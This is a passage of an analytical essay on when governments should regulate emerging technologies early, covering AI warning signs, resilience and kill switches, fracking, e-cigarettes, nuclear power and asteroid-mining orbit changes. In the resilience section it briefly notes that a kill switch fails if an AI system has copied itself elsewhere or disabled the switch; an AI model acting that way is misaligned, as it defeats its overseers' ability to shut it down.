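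**Early-warning signs.** Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air affected the birds first. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find similar signs for AI. Experts list the milestones on the way to some important event, such as machines that match people at most tasks, and draw arrows to show which milestones make others possible. The canaries are milestones that lead to many others, or bottlenecks that all later milestones depend on. The paper advises asking people only about what they know. Machine-learning researchers, for example, should describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists should say which human abilities machines lack.

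In one illustration, progress in recognising the sentiment of a text might be a warning that people will soon be able to build more engaging bots to manipulate voters. Officials could then monitor that research, and citizens could debate it before anyone used the bots in an election.

A canary can show that a capability is getting closer, but not whether anyone will misuse it or how much harm would follow. The map of milestones may also be wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone say that drawing one may be as complicated as a full research project. They illustrate the method with their own suggestions instead of running it with a panel of experts, so its accuracy is unknown. A sudden advance that skips the expected milestones would give no warning.

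People may also disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three canaries: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversational systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots now routinely answer complex queries. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they can't drive everywhere, so it is debatable whether they count as "fully" autonomous. Unless somebody sets a threshold and a response for each sign in advance, such debates can continue while the danger grows.

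### Extreme outcomes and people who react

All these substitutes work best for catastrophes that somebody has already imagined. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (Rowell and Wiener, 2026) therefore treats extreme outcomes separately. The paper, published in September 2026 in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's series *The Next Frontier*, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing.

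Rowell and Wiener advise regulators dealing with "tail risks", which are improbable but extreme, to specify the tail first and then use scenarios to imagine such outcomes before they occur. They count extreme benefits among these outcomes, which a regulator could lose by being too strict. Scenarios are a useful addition to periodic review because the data from an ordinary five-year period will rarely contain an extreme event. They also partly answer Wildavsky's complaint that conceivable evils are endless, since critics can examine a specific scenario and reject it. But a scenario doesn't supply a probability, and a vivid one may seem more likely than it is.

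Rowell and Wiener also identify "reactive" risks, which arise when people respond to a rule by evading it or turning against it. They recommend preparing to cope with the resulting harm as well as trying to prevent it. Coping is possible when a few factories evade a pollution limit, but it may not be when a single violation could be final. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking a ban, the chance of at least one violation would be 63 per cent. A compliance rate that would be excellent for an ordinary rule could be disastrous here, and regulators who monitored only the average would miss the danger.

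### Resilience

Since prediction will sometimes fail, a government can also invest in recovery. In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) define resilience as a system's capacity to recover after harm, which involves both limiting the damage and repairing it quickly. When a storm hits an electricity network, for instance, resilience depends on how many homes lose power and how soon the company restores it.

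Marchant and Stevens divide the tools into procedural and substantive ones. Procedural tools help officials notice harm and change course, and include monitoring after a product goes on sale, mandatory reviews and emergency powers. Substantive tools limit the harm directly, and include stockpiles, backup systems, product recalls and "kill switches" that disable a technology. Officials have to prepare the substantive tools in advance, but they don't need to know exactly what will go wrong, since a stockpile of protective masks, for example, is useful whether a virus comes from a bat or a laboratory.

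Marchant and Stevens argue that strong resilience can justify weaker precautions, but not when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. They say research on modified H5N1 flu, for example, should go ahead only under the strictest safeguards, if at all. By contrast, they judged in 2017 that the risk from superintelligent AI was too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits, and they recommended monitoring and kill switches.

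That classification depended on a forecast, and AI has since advanced so much that "distant" is no longer a safe description. A kill switch also works only if somebody notices the problem in time and the system has not copied itself elsewhere or disabled the switch. By Marchant and Stevens's reasoning, AI systems that could cause irreversible harm belong in the same category as modified flu, while the many AI products that can't cause such harm remain good candidates for resilience.

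Resilience has one important use against existential risk, which is to keep a catastrophe from becoming existential. Reserves of food or medicine may prevent that, and the survivors could then learn from the catastrophe. But stockpiles don't help if the disaster destroys them or leaves nobody to use them.

### Which risks need a fixed limit

Adaptive governance suits a risk if a reliable sign would appear early enough for a government to act before the harm became irreversible. This is true of most harms from cars, drugs and industrial chemicals, and it may be true of some slow threats to the whole world. If the first reliable sign would be the catastrophe itself, or would come too late, limits have to be in force beforehand.

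Most cases are less clear, because a warning might or might not come. Let $p$ be the probability that a technology is dangerous, $D$ the harm it would then do, and $s$ the probability that a warning appears and the government acts on it in time. Let $B$ be the benefit people would lose under a fixed limit. If the limit would prevent the harm, it is the better choice when

$$p(1-s)D > B$$

With $p$ at 5 per cent, $D$ at 300 and $B$ at 5, the government should prefer the limit unless warnings work more than 67 per cent of the time. If the harm were ten times as large, warnings would have to work 97 per cent of the time. None of the substitutes for disaster has a record that could support such a figure.

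The calculation is harder to trust for extinction. Beckstead and Ord consider the stakes so large that even an extremely small risk can have an unacceptable expected harm, and someone who counts all future generations may find that no warning system is good enough. Wildavsky objected to such reasoning in 1979 because a single person's preference, if extended forever, acquires infinite value and always outweighs present interests. His objection is a good reason not to set limits by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. It is weaker when scientists can describe a plausible mechanism, as they can for an engineered pandemic or mirror bacteria.

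A fixed limit is one that nobody may relax merely because nothing has gone wrong so far. A better understanding of the mechanism or a reliable method of containment could still justify lifting it.

Precautions can be narrow. Bostrom suggests several ways to prevent an accident with tiny self-replicating machines, such as keeping them in sealed environments or making them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild. If engineers had to observe limits like these, they could experiment freely with everything else. The NIH similarly prohibited only a few recombinant DNA experiments outright.

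Some technologies need the limit at a particular stage. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss one such technology in a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere might cool the planet, but if a government started and then suddenly stopped, the abrupt warming could be catastrophic. Regulators can adapt the rules for computer models and small studies as results come in, but they can't treat full deployment as a trial, because withdrawing permission after a few decades might be more dangerous than continuing.

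## The arguments over governing a technology whose risk is low today

A fixed limit makes sense when scientists can describe how a technology might cause a catastrophe without warning. They have no such description for most new technologies, which do little harm at first. Some people think these technologies could do much more harm later, but nobody can yet show whether they are right.

In 2016 the US Department of Commerce asked for comments on the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects such as thermostats and door locks that connect to the internet. Privacy advocates wanted legal requirements to stop companies from tracking users. IBM advised the department to "wait and see," according to *Future Proofing Law*.

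### The case for starting early

The argument for making revisable rules while the risk is still low has four premises:

1. A technology that is nearly harmless now may become dangerous.
2. As it spreads, more people profit from it or depend on it, so it becomes harder to control.
3. While it is young, rules cost little and few people oppose them.
4. If an early rule turns out to be mistaken, the government can revise it.

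The second premise is the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. The fourth premise is meant to address the first half, that nobody knows enough at the start to write a good rule.

A simple formula shows how the premises fit together. Let $g$ be the probability that the technology becomes dangerous and $H$ the harm it would then do. Let $e$ be the probability that rules would prevent the harm if the government started now, and $l$ the probability that they would if it waited. Let $C$ be the extra cost of starting now, including any benefits people lose. Starting now is worthwhile when

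$$g(e - l)H > C$$

Suppose the technology has a 10 per cent chance of becoming dangerous and would then cause 1,000 units of harm. If early rules would prevent the harm 60 per cent of the time and late rules 30 per cent of the time, starting now is worth up to 30 units. Someone who prefers to wait may think that the chance of danger is tiny or unknowable, that late rules would work almost as well, or that early rules have far greater downsides than they seem to.

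### Forecasting the danger

Critics object that lawmakers are bad at predicting technology, so an early rule will probably target the wrong thing. The example they most often cite is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992.

In 1987 Sony introduced digital audio tape. Each copy of an ordinary cassette sounds worse than the last, but digital copies are perfect, so record companies feared that people would stop buying music. The chair of a House subcommittee opened a hearing in March 1992 by calling digital recording "a revolution" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Digital Audio Recording*, 1992). Congress then passed a law, described in Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026), that put a 2 per cent levy on digital music recorders, to be shared among record companies, publishers and musicians. The law also made manufacturers build in a lock that stopped people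 from making copies of copies. In return, people could copy music for their own use without being sued.

Digital audio tape never became popular, and people copied music on computers instead. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how legal definitions go wrong, points out that the Act excluded recordings stored on anything that also held computer programs, such as a hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, an appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device. The Act became obsolete in less than six years. The royalty fund, which held over $5 million in 2000, was empty by 2015.

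This is weaker evidence against forecasting than it looks. Authors Alliance argues that any technologist could have told Congress in 1992 that music would not stay on music equipment, because a computer can process digital sound like any other data. Congress didn't ask, and that is easier to fix than being unable to predict the change. An adaptive version of the Act could also have required tracking how people copied music, and Congress could have extended or dropped the levy as they moved to computers.

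Lawmakers sometimes foresee a danger correctly but not the form it will take. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to get around the ban with missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, and so didn't count as being "in orbit". It didn't agree to a ban on such missiles until 1979. The original ban was worth having, but it defined the weapon too narrowly.

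People chose these cases to illustrate failure, so they cannot be used to estimate how often early rules fail, but they do show how a bad definition makes a rule less effective. In the numerical example, if a poorly aimed rule prevented the harm only 40 per cent of the time instead of 60, starting early would be worth 10 instead of 30. Forecasting errors therefore weaken the case for a detailed rule about a particular device much more than the case for finding out how people use it.

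### How industries become entrenched

*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley, 2016) provides the best-documented support for the second premise. It examines why American agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or autonomous vehicles. Wansley, a legal scholar, blames the combination of administrative law and interest groups. Before an agency can make a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, answer comments, estimate costs and benefits, and prepare to defend its reasoning in court. Each step requires information that nobody has about a new technology, so the agency waits. Meanwhile the firms grow, merge, hire lobbyists and form trade associations, so they can block a rule by the time the agency is able to justify one.

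Fracking means pumping liquid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. In 1998 George Mitchell, an independent gas producer in Texas, worked out how to combine it with horizontal drilling to extract gas from shale. Wansley thinks this was the best time for strict regulation, because only small producers had a stake in the method. In 2005 Congress exempted most fracking from a permit system that protects drinking water. The campaign group Common Cause found that the industry's yearly spending on lobbying rose from $29.1 million in 2001 to $110.2 million in 2010, and by then some local economies depended on drilling.

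In 2015 the Department of the Interior tried to make companies disclose the chemicals they used for fracking on federal and tribal land. A judge suspended the rule, stressing that nobody had confirmed a case of fracking contaminating groundwater. Disclosure might have helped scientists find out whether fracking was contaminating it.

The e-cigarette industry changed even faster. Small independent companies dominated it until 2012, when the tobacco company Lorillard bought the brand blu for $135 million. Other large tobacco companies soon bought or launched brands too. Wansley points out that these companies might once have sided with health campaigners against a rival product, but now had a reason to defend it. The public was also getting used to e-cigarettes. The share of American high school students who had used one in the past month rose from 1.5 per cent in 2011 to 13.4 per cent in 2014.

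Wansley concedes that these cases cannot prove the general claim, and both have other explanations. Fracking was a new technique in an old industry that already knew how to lobby, so its supporters may never have been weak. With e-cigarettes, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acted early. In 2009 it refused entry to a shipment on the grounds that e-cigarettes were unapproved drug devices, but it lost in court the following year. The tobacco companies had not yet moved in, so the obstacle was the limits of the agency's legal authority. In May 2016, two months after Wansley's article came out, the FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes, even though the large tobacco companies were by then selling them. Entrenchment seems to delay and weaken rules more often than it prevents them, so in the formula $l$ is lower than $e$ but well above zero.

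If most people have come to like a product, their opposition to a ban may be a democratic reason not to impose one. A government that acts early so that people never get used to a product limits what later voters can choose. Wansley therefore considers the case for early action stronger when the aim is to prevent lobbying than when it is to prevent a change in public opinion.

Wansley had the opposite worry about autonomous vehicles, that a single notorious crash could turn the public against a technology that might save thousands of lives. If so, careful early testing would protect the technology as well as the public. No crash has had that effect so far, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

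Critics of early regulation reply that rules entrench firms too. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that lawmakers who know little about a technology seek advice from the companies that know most, and that these companies recommend rules they can easily meet. When Mississippi required social media sites to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, while the largest platforms could afford to comply. Similarly, the levy on digital recorders was meant to benefit creators, but about 38 per cent of the money went to six record labels.

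So the structure of the industry matters more than the age of the technology. If many start-ups are competing, none is powerful enough to dictate the rules, and a government that acts early avoids a later fight with a large lobby. If a few large companies dominate from the start, as they may when a technology needs enormous investment, early rules are likely to suit those companies, and the government gains less by acting early.

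### What early rules cost

Early rules may meet little resistance. In *Regulating Emerging Technologies* (2009), the legal scholar Gregory Mandel argued that firms and campaigners are more open to cooperation early on, because they have invested less in any particular arrangement and do not yet know how it will affect them.

But a rule that meets little opposition can still do harm. The people who would lose most from it may be future users who have never heard of the technology, so they cannot lobby for it. Dickinson describes the same problem at the FDA. People blame the agency when it approves a harmful drug, but patients who die because it delayed a good one don't know that the drug would have saved them. Its staff therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

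An early limit can therefore cause more deaths than it prevents, particularly when the new technology would replace something deadly. Smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year. If e-cigarettes could eventually reduce those deaths by 1 per cent, keeping them off the market would lead to about 4,800 more deaths for each year without that benefit. In 2013 researchers in New Zealand published a trial with 657 smokers who wanted to quit. After six months, 7.3 per cent of those given e-cigarettes were not smoking, compared with 5.8 per cent of those given nicotine patches and 4.1 per cent of those given placebo e-cigarettes. The differences were too small to show whether e-cigarettes worked better, so a regulator at the time could not have known whether a ban would prevent deaths or cause them.

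Nuclear power is the most disputed example. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, says that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear energy could have prevented if regulation had not made it so expensive, but it gives no calculation. The claim assumes that regulation, rather than interest rates or badly managed construction, made the plants too expensive, that utilities burned coal instead, and that looser rules would not have led to accidents that killed people or turned the public against nuclear power. Coal smoke is deadly enough for the figure to be plausible if all three assumptions are true, but people disagree most about the first.

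Even if the figure is right, the nuclear case is better evidence against rules that regulators keep tightening and seldom relax than against early rules. Much of the American regulation that critics blame dates from the 1970s and the years after the Three Mile Island accident, when utilities had already built or ordered many reactors. The case also shows how revising rules can cause problems, because regulators changed their requirements while plants were under construction and builders had to redo finished work. A regulator can avoid this by applying new requirements only to plants not yet under construction, but the older plants then remain less safe.

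Early governance of a speculative danger also uses attention and money that could go to greater risks, including ones that are already killing people. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer (2022) observes that by the time policymakers begin to understand one technological problem, a more pressing one has displaced it. Agencies that try to oversee everything soon run out of staff.

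The objection that governing a low-risk technology diverts resources from present harms is stronger for some resources than for others. Assigning three analysts to follow a new field takes little away from efforts to reduce existing harms such as smoking. Legislative time is much scarcer. Few technology bills pass in the United States, and a campaign for one law may well displace another. The objection therefore applies more strongly to new statutes than to monitoring by an existing agency. Starting early can also save attention if it spares a government from designing a whole system of regulation during an emergency.

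### Whether early rules are revised

Everything so far depends on how long a mistaken rule lasts. Suppose the early rule in the numerical example costs 2 a year. If the technology becomes dangerous, the rule stays in force for 30 years and costs 60. If it doesn't, a review after five years should end the rule at a cost of 10, but the review may fail, in which case the unnecessary rule also lasts 30 years. Let $r$ be the probability that the review works. With a 10 per cent chance of danger, the expected cost is

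$$0.1 \times 60 + 0.9 \times \left[10r + 60(1-r)\right] = 60 - 45r$$

The early rule is worth up to 30, so it is justified only if $r$ is above two-thirds. It is therefore justified for a government that always revises its rules, but not for one that never does.

Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 per cent of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17 per cent had been updated only once. This suggests that a rule will probably stay as it is unless somebody has arranged for it to change. It doesn't mean that $r$ is below a third, because some of those regulations may have needed no change, and the survey covered regulations in general, not just those with a planned review.

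A legislature can also revise a rule and make it worse. The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to deal with hackers, when computers were unfamiliar and many of the targets people worried about belonged to the government. Dickinson describes how Congress amended it in 1996 to cover practically any machine connected to the internet and to let private parties sue under it. As computers spread to every office, a broad reading of the law meant that an employee who checked personal email at work against company policy could be committing a federal crime. Courts disagreed about this reading for years, until the Supreme Court rejected it in 2021 in the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for personal reasons.

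The law that needed correcting was therefore partly the product of a revision. Congress had widened it without anticipating how ordinary computer use would become, and no data on the harmless users it caught prompted a timely correction. By contrast, the National Institutes of Health relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines within a few years. It controlled its own rules, had evidence about safety and heard constantly from researchers who wanted change. A promise to revise a rule is much more credible when these conditions are in place before the rule takes effect.

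### The case for waiting

People who oppose early governance have more than a list of objections. They have a positive argument:

1. In the long run, new technologies have usually done more good than harm.
2. Lawmakers cannot identify the exceptions early, because much of the relevant knowledge appears only as people use a technology.
3. General laws against fraud, negligence and dangerous products already apply to new technologies, and courts can adapt them case by case.
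4. A law written for one technology tends to outlast its purpose and to favour the firms that helped to write it.

It follows that governments should let people try new technologies without asking permission, and should deal with harms as they appear. This default is called permissionless innovation, and Thierer is its best-known advocate.

Even some people who want governments to prepare for dangerous AI accept the first premise. Winter and Bullock use it as a rule of thumb, and they think the hands-off American approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than the Audio Home Recording Act. But an average is weak evidence about the worst case, and the historical record cannot include a technology that ended civilisation.

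Dickinson supports the second premise with the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner could collect it. Dickinson's example is alcohol. Researchers have been interested in whether moderate drinking is good or bad for health for at least a century and still disagree, so lawmakers can hardly expect to know the right rules for generative AI. This is a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't clearly favour waiting. If a century has not settled the question for alcohol, a government that waits for an answer about AI may wait forever. Governments also set drinking ages and limits for drivers while the health effects of moderate drinking remain disputed.

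General law has the advantage of applying to everyone, whatever technology they use, so fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. Courts also hear cases after the event, when they know what happened. But a lawsuit requires a victim who can show who caused the harm, and a defendant who can pay. Causation can be hard to prove. In fracking cases, for example, a polluted well may have several possible causes, and often nobody tested the water beforehand. The defendant's ability to pay matters most for very large harms. Suppose a firm with $10 million in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the firm's expected loss is only $100,000, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a thousandth of the incentive for caution that it should have.

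Thierer would supplement the courts with soft law, which he recommends for its flexibility. This includes codes of conduct, technical standards, private certification and "sandboxes", in which firms test products under relaxed rules. Enforceable remedies such as product recalls, liability suits and action against deceptive practices back up these tools. This arrangement is attractive when the harm is modest and firms know that a regulator could act. But if an industry has become powerful enough to block new laws, the threat behind the soft law weakens, so the entrenchment that Wansley describes is a problem for Thierer's approach too.

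Critics of early regulation disagree on this point. Dickinson complains that agencies increasingly replace formal rules with guidance and informal enforcement, which makes the agencies less transparent and accountable. On that view, some of the flexibility Thierer values comes from avoiding the procedures that protect the public and smaller firms.

Thierer's exception to his case against precaution covers more than existential threats. He writes that precaution is most justifiable when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. A technology whose risk is low today could still threaten irreversible or catastrophic harm later. Thierer and the supporters of early governance therefore agree more than their public positions suggest, and differ mostly over how much evidence of a future catastrophe a government needs before it acts.

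Winter and Bullock illustrate this point with nuclear weapons. Almost nobody, however strongly they believe in markets, would let private citizens buy them freely. Winter and Bullock conclude that people who want no new rules for AI usually assume, often without saying so, that AI will never become that powerful. They also think it would have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone had begun to develop them, and they want governments to build capacity before writing detailed rules for AI.

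### Four ways of governing now

Much of the dispute arises because "governing now" can mean four different things. A government can monitor research, prices and accidents, require developers to report what they are doing, publish voluntary guidelines, or set binding limits such as licences, caps and bans. The table gives a rough judgement of how strongly the main objections apply to each.

| What the government does | Forecasts are poor | Rules stick | People lose benefits | Greater risks need the resources |
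|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches | Weakly | Weakly | Hardly at all | Weakly |
| Requires reports | Moderately | Moderately | Weakly | Moderately |
| Publishes guidelines | Moderately | Moderately | Weakly | Weakly |
| Sets binding limits | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |

Monitoring a technology costs so little that it can be worthwhile even if it never ends. Suppose it costs 0.1 a year for 30 years, or 3 in total, and raises the chance that later rules would prevent the harm from 30 to 35 per cent. With the earlier figures, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5, which exceeds the cost. Uncertainty about where a technology is going is the reason to monitor it, so poor forecasting is hardly an objection. Monitoring can still fail if officials follow the wrong indicator or developers withhold important facts.

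Mandatory reporting can uncover such facts, but it requires legal authority and a definition of who must report. A definition can leave out things it should cover, as the Audio Home Recording Act left out computers, though a gap in reporting does less damage than a misplaced ban. Reporting burdens small firms the most. It can also provoke disputes, as the chemical disclosure rule for fracking did.

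Insurers, customers and courts may come to treat voluntary guidelines as the normal standard of care, and Dickinson notes that dominant firms like to present their own practices as everyone's "best practices". If a guideline reflects those practices, it can disadvantage a competitor with a different design, even though no legislature voted for it.

Cheaper measures, such as monitoring and reporting, avoid most of the objections but do less to prevent entrenchment, because an industry can grow just as fast while officials watch it. They can give an agency the information it needs to justify a rule, which shortens the delay that Wansley blames for entrenchment, but only if the agency has the legal power to use that information.

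Wansley would go further and combine a temporary ban with an experiment. For fracking, companies would have entered their proposed drilling sites in a lottery. The Environmental Protection Agency would have randomly assigned each site to ordinary drilling, drilling with extra precautions or no drilling, and then compared the groundwater. Drilling elsewhere would have been illegal until the experiment ended, after which the agency would have had to start making a rule or lift the ban. Companies would have had a reason to enter many sites, since each one gave them another chance to drill.

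The temporary ban is binding, so people lose benefits while it lasts, but it addresses two of the objections because it produces the missing knowledge and ends unless the agency makes a rule. It is much better suited to risks like a polluted well than to risks like a self-replicating organism. Wansley does not recommend it for catastrophic risks, where randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical, or for harms that take decades to appear, where the ban could not really be temporary.

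### The facts that would decide it

The two general arguments cannot settle whether to govern a particular technology early, or how strictly. That depends on facts about the technology, the people who make it and the government that would regulate it:

- **How the danger would grow.** If scientists can describe a mechanism and name an indicator that would rise first, a government knows what to watch and can prepare a response. If they can describe a catastrophe but no warning sign, the case for an early limit is stronger. If they can describe neither, a specific limit is guesswork.
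- **How fast it would grow.** A government that needs three years to respond can afford to wait if the danger would take twenty years to develop, but not if it would take two.
- **Who already profits.** Early rules gain the most when small firms are about to become a powerful industry. They gain much less when an established industry controls the technology from the start, or when demand is so weak that no industry is likely to form.
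- **What the technology would replace.** Delay costs many lives if the alternative is coal smoke or cigarettes, and few if the technology is a slightly better version of something safe.
- **Whether the harm can be repaired.** Courts and recalls can deal with a faulty thermostat. They can do nothing about an extinct species or a microbe that has spread around the world.
- **Whether the rule would reach the people who create the risk.** Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. A limit is more useful if the work requires rare equipment or materials that a few governments can control.
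- **Who can relax the rule.** If an agency can loosen it as soon as the evidence allows, a mistake may last a few years. If only a legislature can, the people affected may have to live with it for decades.

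## Two test cases: asteroid orbits and mirror bacteria

Asteroid mining and mirror bacteria both pose very little risk today, since no company has mined an asteroid and no laboratory has built a bacterium out of mirror-image molecules. Some researchers nevertheless want rules for both now. The two cases are useful to compare because whether early rules make sense depends on very different facts in each.

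### How mining could move an asteroid

Observatories around the world report asteroids to a shared catalogue, which specialists use to predict impacts up to a century ahead. They can do this because natural orbits are very regular. Jordan Stone (2025) argues that mining could make them less regular. Stone's proposal, written with three colleagues, won a prize from the B612 Foundation, an American asteroid-defence group.

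Asteroids are hard to approach because they have irregular shapes and spin at different speeds, so a spacecraft could hit one by accident. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately struck a 160-metre asteroid and changed its orbit around a larger one. Mining could also shift an orbit without a collision. Rock that flies off during digging pushes the asteroid the other way, and so does a spacecraft taking off. Removing mass changes the gravitational pull between an asteroid and its neighbours. An asteroid also absorbs heat from sunlight and gives it off again as it turns, which produces a tiny thrust that solar panels or shiny equipment could strengthen. Uneven forces might spin an asteroid until it broke into pieces.

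Stone thinks that none of these effects is likely to matter much alone, but that they could add up over decades. A rough calculation supports this for small asteroids. If something changes an asteroid's speed along its orbit by $\Delta v$, then after time $t$ its position has shifted by about

$$x \approx 3\,\Delta v\,t$$

Changing an asteroid's speed by 1 millimetre per second shifts its position by about 1,900 kilometres in 20 years and 9,500 kilometres, three-quarters of the Earth's diameter, in a century. Miners would cause that change by throwing off rock at 100 metres per second, all in the same direction, in amounts of about 10 tonnes for an asteroid 100 metres wide and 10,000 tonnes for one 1 kilometre wide. Accidental shifts are therefore much more likely for asteroids that could devastate a region than for those that could threaten civilisation. Stone accepts this as the main argument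 against worrying about such accidents soon, but adds that miners may prefer larger asteroids.

A shifted orbit also makes the catalogue wrong. A company may regard its plans as a trade secret, and astronomers can't check an asteroid that is out of view. In 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view while it still seemed to have about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. NASA ruled out that impact only after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026. If someone altered the path of such an asteroid while it was out of sight, there might be little time to build and launch a mission to deflect it. In the scenario Stone finds most realistic, negligence gradually raises an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth in 2040 from 0.5 to 10 per cent, and somebody has to deflect it.

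### How large the risk is

Stone considers the risk plausibly negligible until the 2040s. The American company AstroForge launched a probe towards a near-Earth asteroid in February 2025 but lost contact with it on the way. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median prediction was that space mining would become profitable in 2068.

Stone tentatively puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from altered orbits in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, and of a regional catastrophe at about 1 in 50. The usual estimate for an existential catastrophe from a natural impact is 1 in 1,000,000. Stone says these are not "business as usual" figures, and that a catastrophe requiring an international response is very likely if nobody addresses the problem. Stone's figures are guesses, since almost nobody has studied accidental changes to orbits.

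The existential figure looks too high for accidents. An accidental push is in a random direction, so it is about as likely to move an asteroid off a collision course as onto one. Many such pushes would leave the average rate of impacts roughly at its natural level, but people would no longer know which asteroids will miss. Toby Ord estimates that the chance of an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth is about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but 1 in 120,000 in the next one, because astronomers have tracked most of these asteroids and found none on course to hit. Even if miners made the tracking data useless for all of them, the chance would rise only to about 1 in 6,000, and many impacts of that size would not be existential catastrophes.

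A figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore makes sense only if people start moving large asteroids close to the Earth on purpose, for example to mine them in orbit. NASA planned to bring a boulder from an asteroid into orbit around the Moon, but dropped the plan in 2017. Stone thinks the danger of moving large asteroids close to the Earth is so obvious that people will probably take it seriously, and worries more about the accidental shifts. The regional figure is easier to defend, because small asteroids are easier to move and astronomers have not found most of them.

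### The proposed panel and its deadline

Stone wants an international Panel on Asteroid Orbit Alteration. It would collect research, publish and regularly update guidelines, pass data from mining companies to astronomers, and advise governments. Before a launch, an operator might have to predict how far the mission could shift the asteroid. The panel could set a maximum shift for each of the roughly 2,500 known asteroids whose orbits come close enough to Earth to be potentially hazardous. This would be planned adaptation with a clear indicator and trigger, if the panel also reviewed its guidelines on fixed dates.

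The guidelines would be soft law. Stone would model them on the policy for preventing microbes from contaminating other worlds, which scientists wrote and space agencies and companies generally follow. Governments could also make compliance with the guidelines a condition of a mining licence, and insurers could charge careless companies more. But the ethicist Evie Kendal told Space Daily that for both asteroid mining and planetary defence, "we can no longer rely on non-binding agreements".

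Even if the danger is two decades away, Stone argues for acting before countries decide the norms for using space resources. A United Nations working group is due to decide them in 2027, and Stone expects a decision by 2028. This is the argument from entrenchment, because after that companies would be used to working without oversight and would resist it.

But Stone also expects a wake-up call, such as a small asteroid that somebody has to deflect or that does limited damage, before anything extremely catastrophic happens. That makes the deadline less strict, because governments could still tighten the rules after the first incident. Stone replies that the world still has nuclear weapons after several wake-up calls.

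### Accidents and weapons

Carl Sagan warned in the 1990s that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a 2024 analysis for philanthropists, concludes that such an attack is unlikely. An asteroid is a poor weapon because it is indiscriminate, works only once, is hard to hide and takes months to arrive. Defence is also easier than attack, because the attacker has to hit the Earth and the defender only has to make the asteroid miss. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible would find biological weapons far cheaper.

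The analysis accepts that the threat may grow if people settle other planets, since a colony on Mars could attack the Earth without suffering the effects. It still advises against funding measures that address only this weapon, because nobody can predict which weapons will exist in the distant future. It recommends general capacity for arms control and better governance of space resources, which would be useful against many threats.

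The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because Founders Pledge is concerned with deliberate attack and Stone mostly with accidents. Most of the reasons for dismissing an attack don't apply to an accident. A mining company could shift an orbit by mistake even if it has no motive to attack and asteroids make bad weapons. Stone, too, asks for better governance of space resources. For readers who do worry about weapons, Founders Pledge lists limits on how close to the Earth miners may bring material, and a system for sharing reports of accidents. Both would fit into Stone's guidelines.

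They do disagree about whether to build an institution for a single speculative danger. The advice against "picking winners" is an objection to creating a large new body for asteroid orbits, since the money might do more good elsewhere, but it is a much weaker objection to adding a reporting duty to principles that governments are already negotiating. Stone also suggests that the existing International Asteroid Warning Network could take on some of the work. Starting there would be mostly consistent with both arguments, although Stone thinks the full workload would far exceed what the network does now.

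### What the United Nations has done since

*Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, published by the UN's space office (UNOOSA), sets out the group's five-year plan, under which it should finish recommended principles in 2027. The UN space committee would then have to agree on them by consensus, and the General Assembly might adopt them.

In July 2025 the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, published a version titled *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. It does not mention asteroid orbits, but it would require countries to avoid creating hazards to human life and to tell the UN and scientists what they are doing and where. A country could reasonably read both duties as covering changes to an asteroid's orbit, though a company could just as easily overlook them.

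The draft also lets countries review and revise the principles in light of new information. This falls short of planned adaptation because the clause sets no date for a review and requires nobody to collect evidence. One member proposed regular reviews. The closest thing in the draft to Stone's panel is a body of expert advisers, which is listed among the ideas on which members had not reached a common understanding.

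The group issued further drafts in October and December 2025. In April 2026 its chair reported on its progress to the 65th session of the Legal Subcommittee of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The group planned to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six more meetings from 24 September, aiming to reach consensus by 2027. At the same session, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation said that no further binding agreements were needed.

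Stone's timetable has therefore held up so far, but the rules could still change after the 2027 deadline. The principles would be open to revision, and the United States and Luxembourg, which already allow companies to mine in space, could add conditions to their licences at any time. A country that wants the principles to mention orbits still has good reason to ask before 2027, because under consensus any single member can block a later amendment.

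### Mirror bacteria

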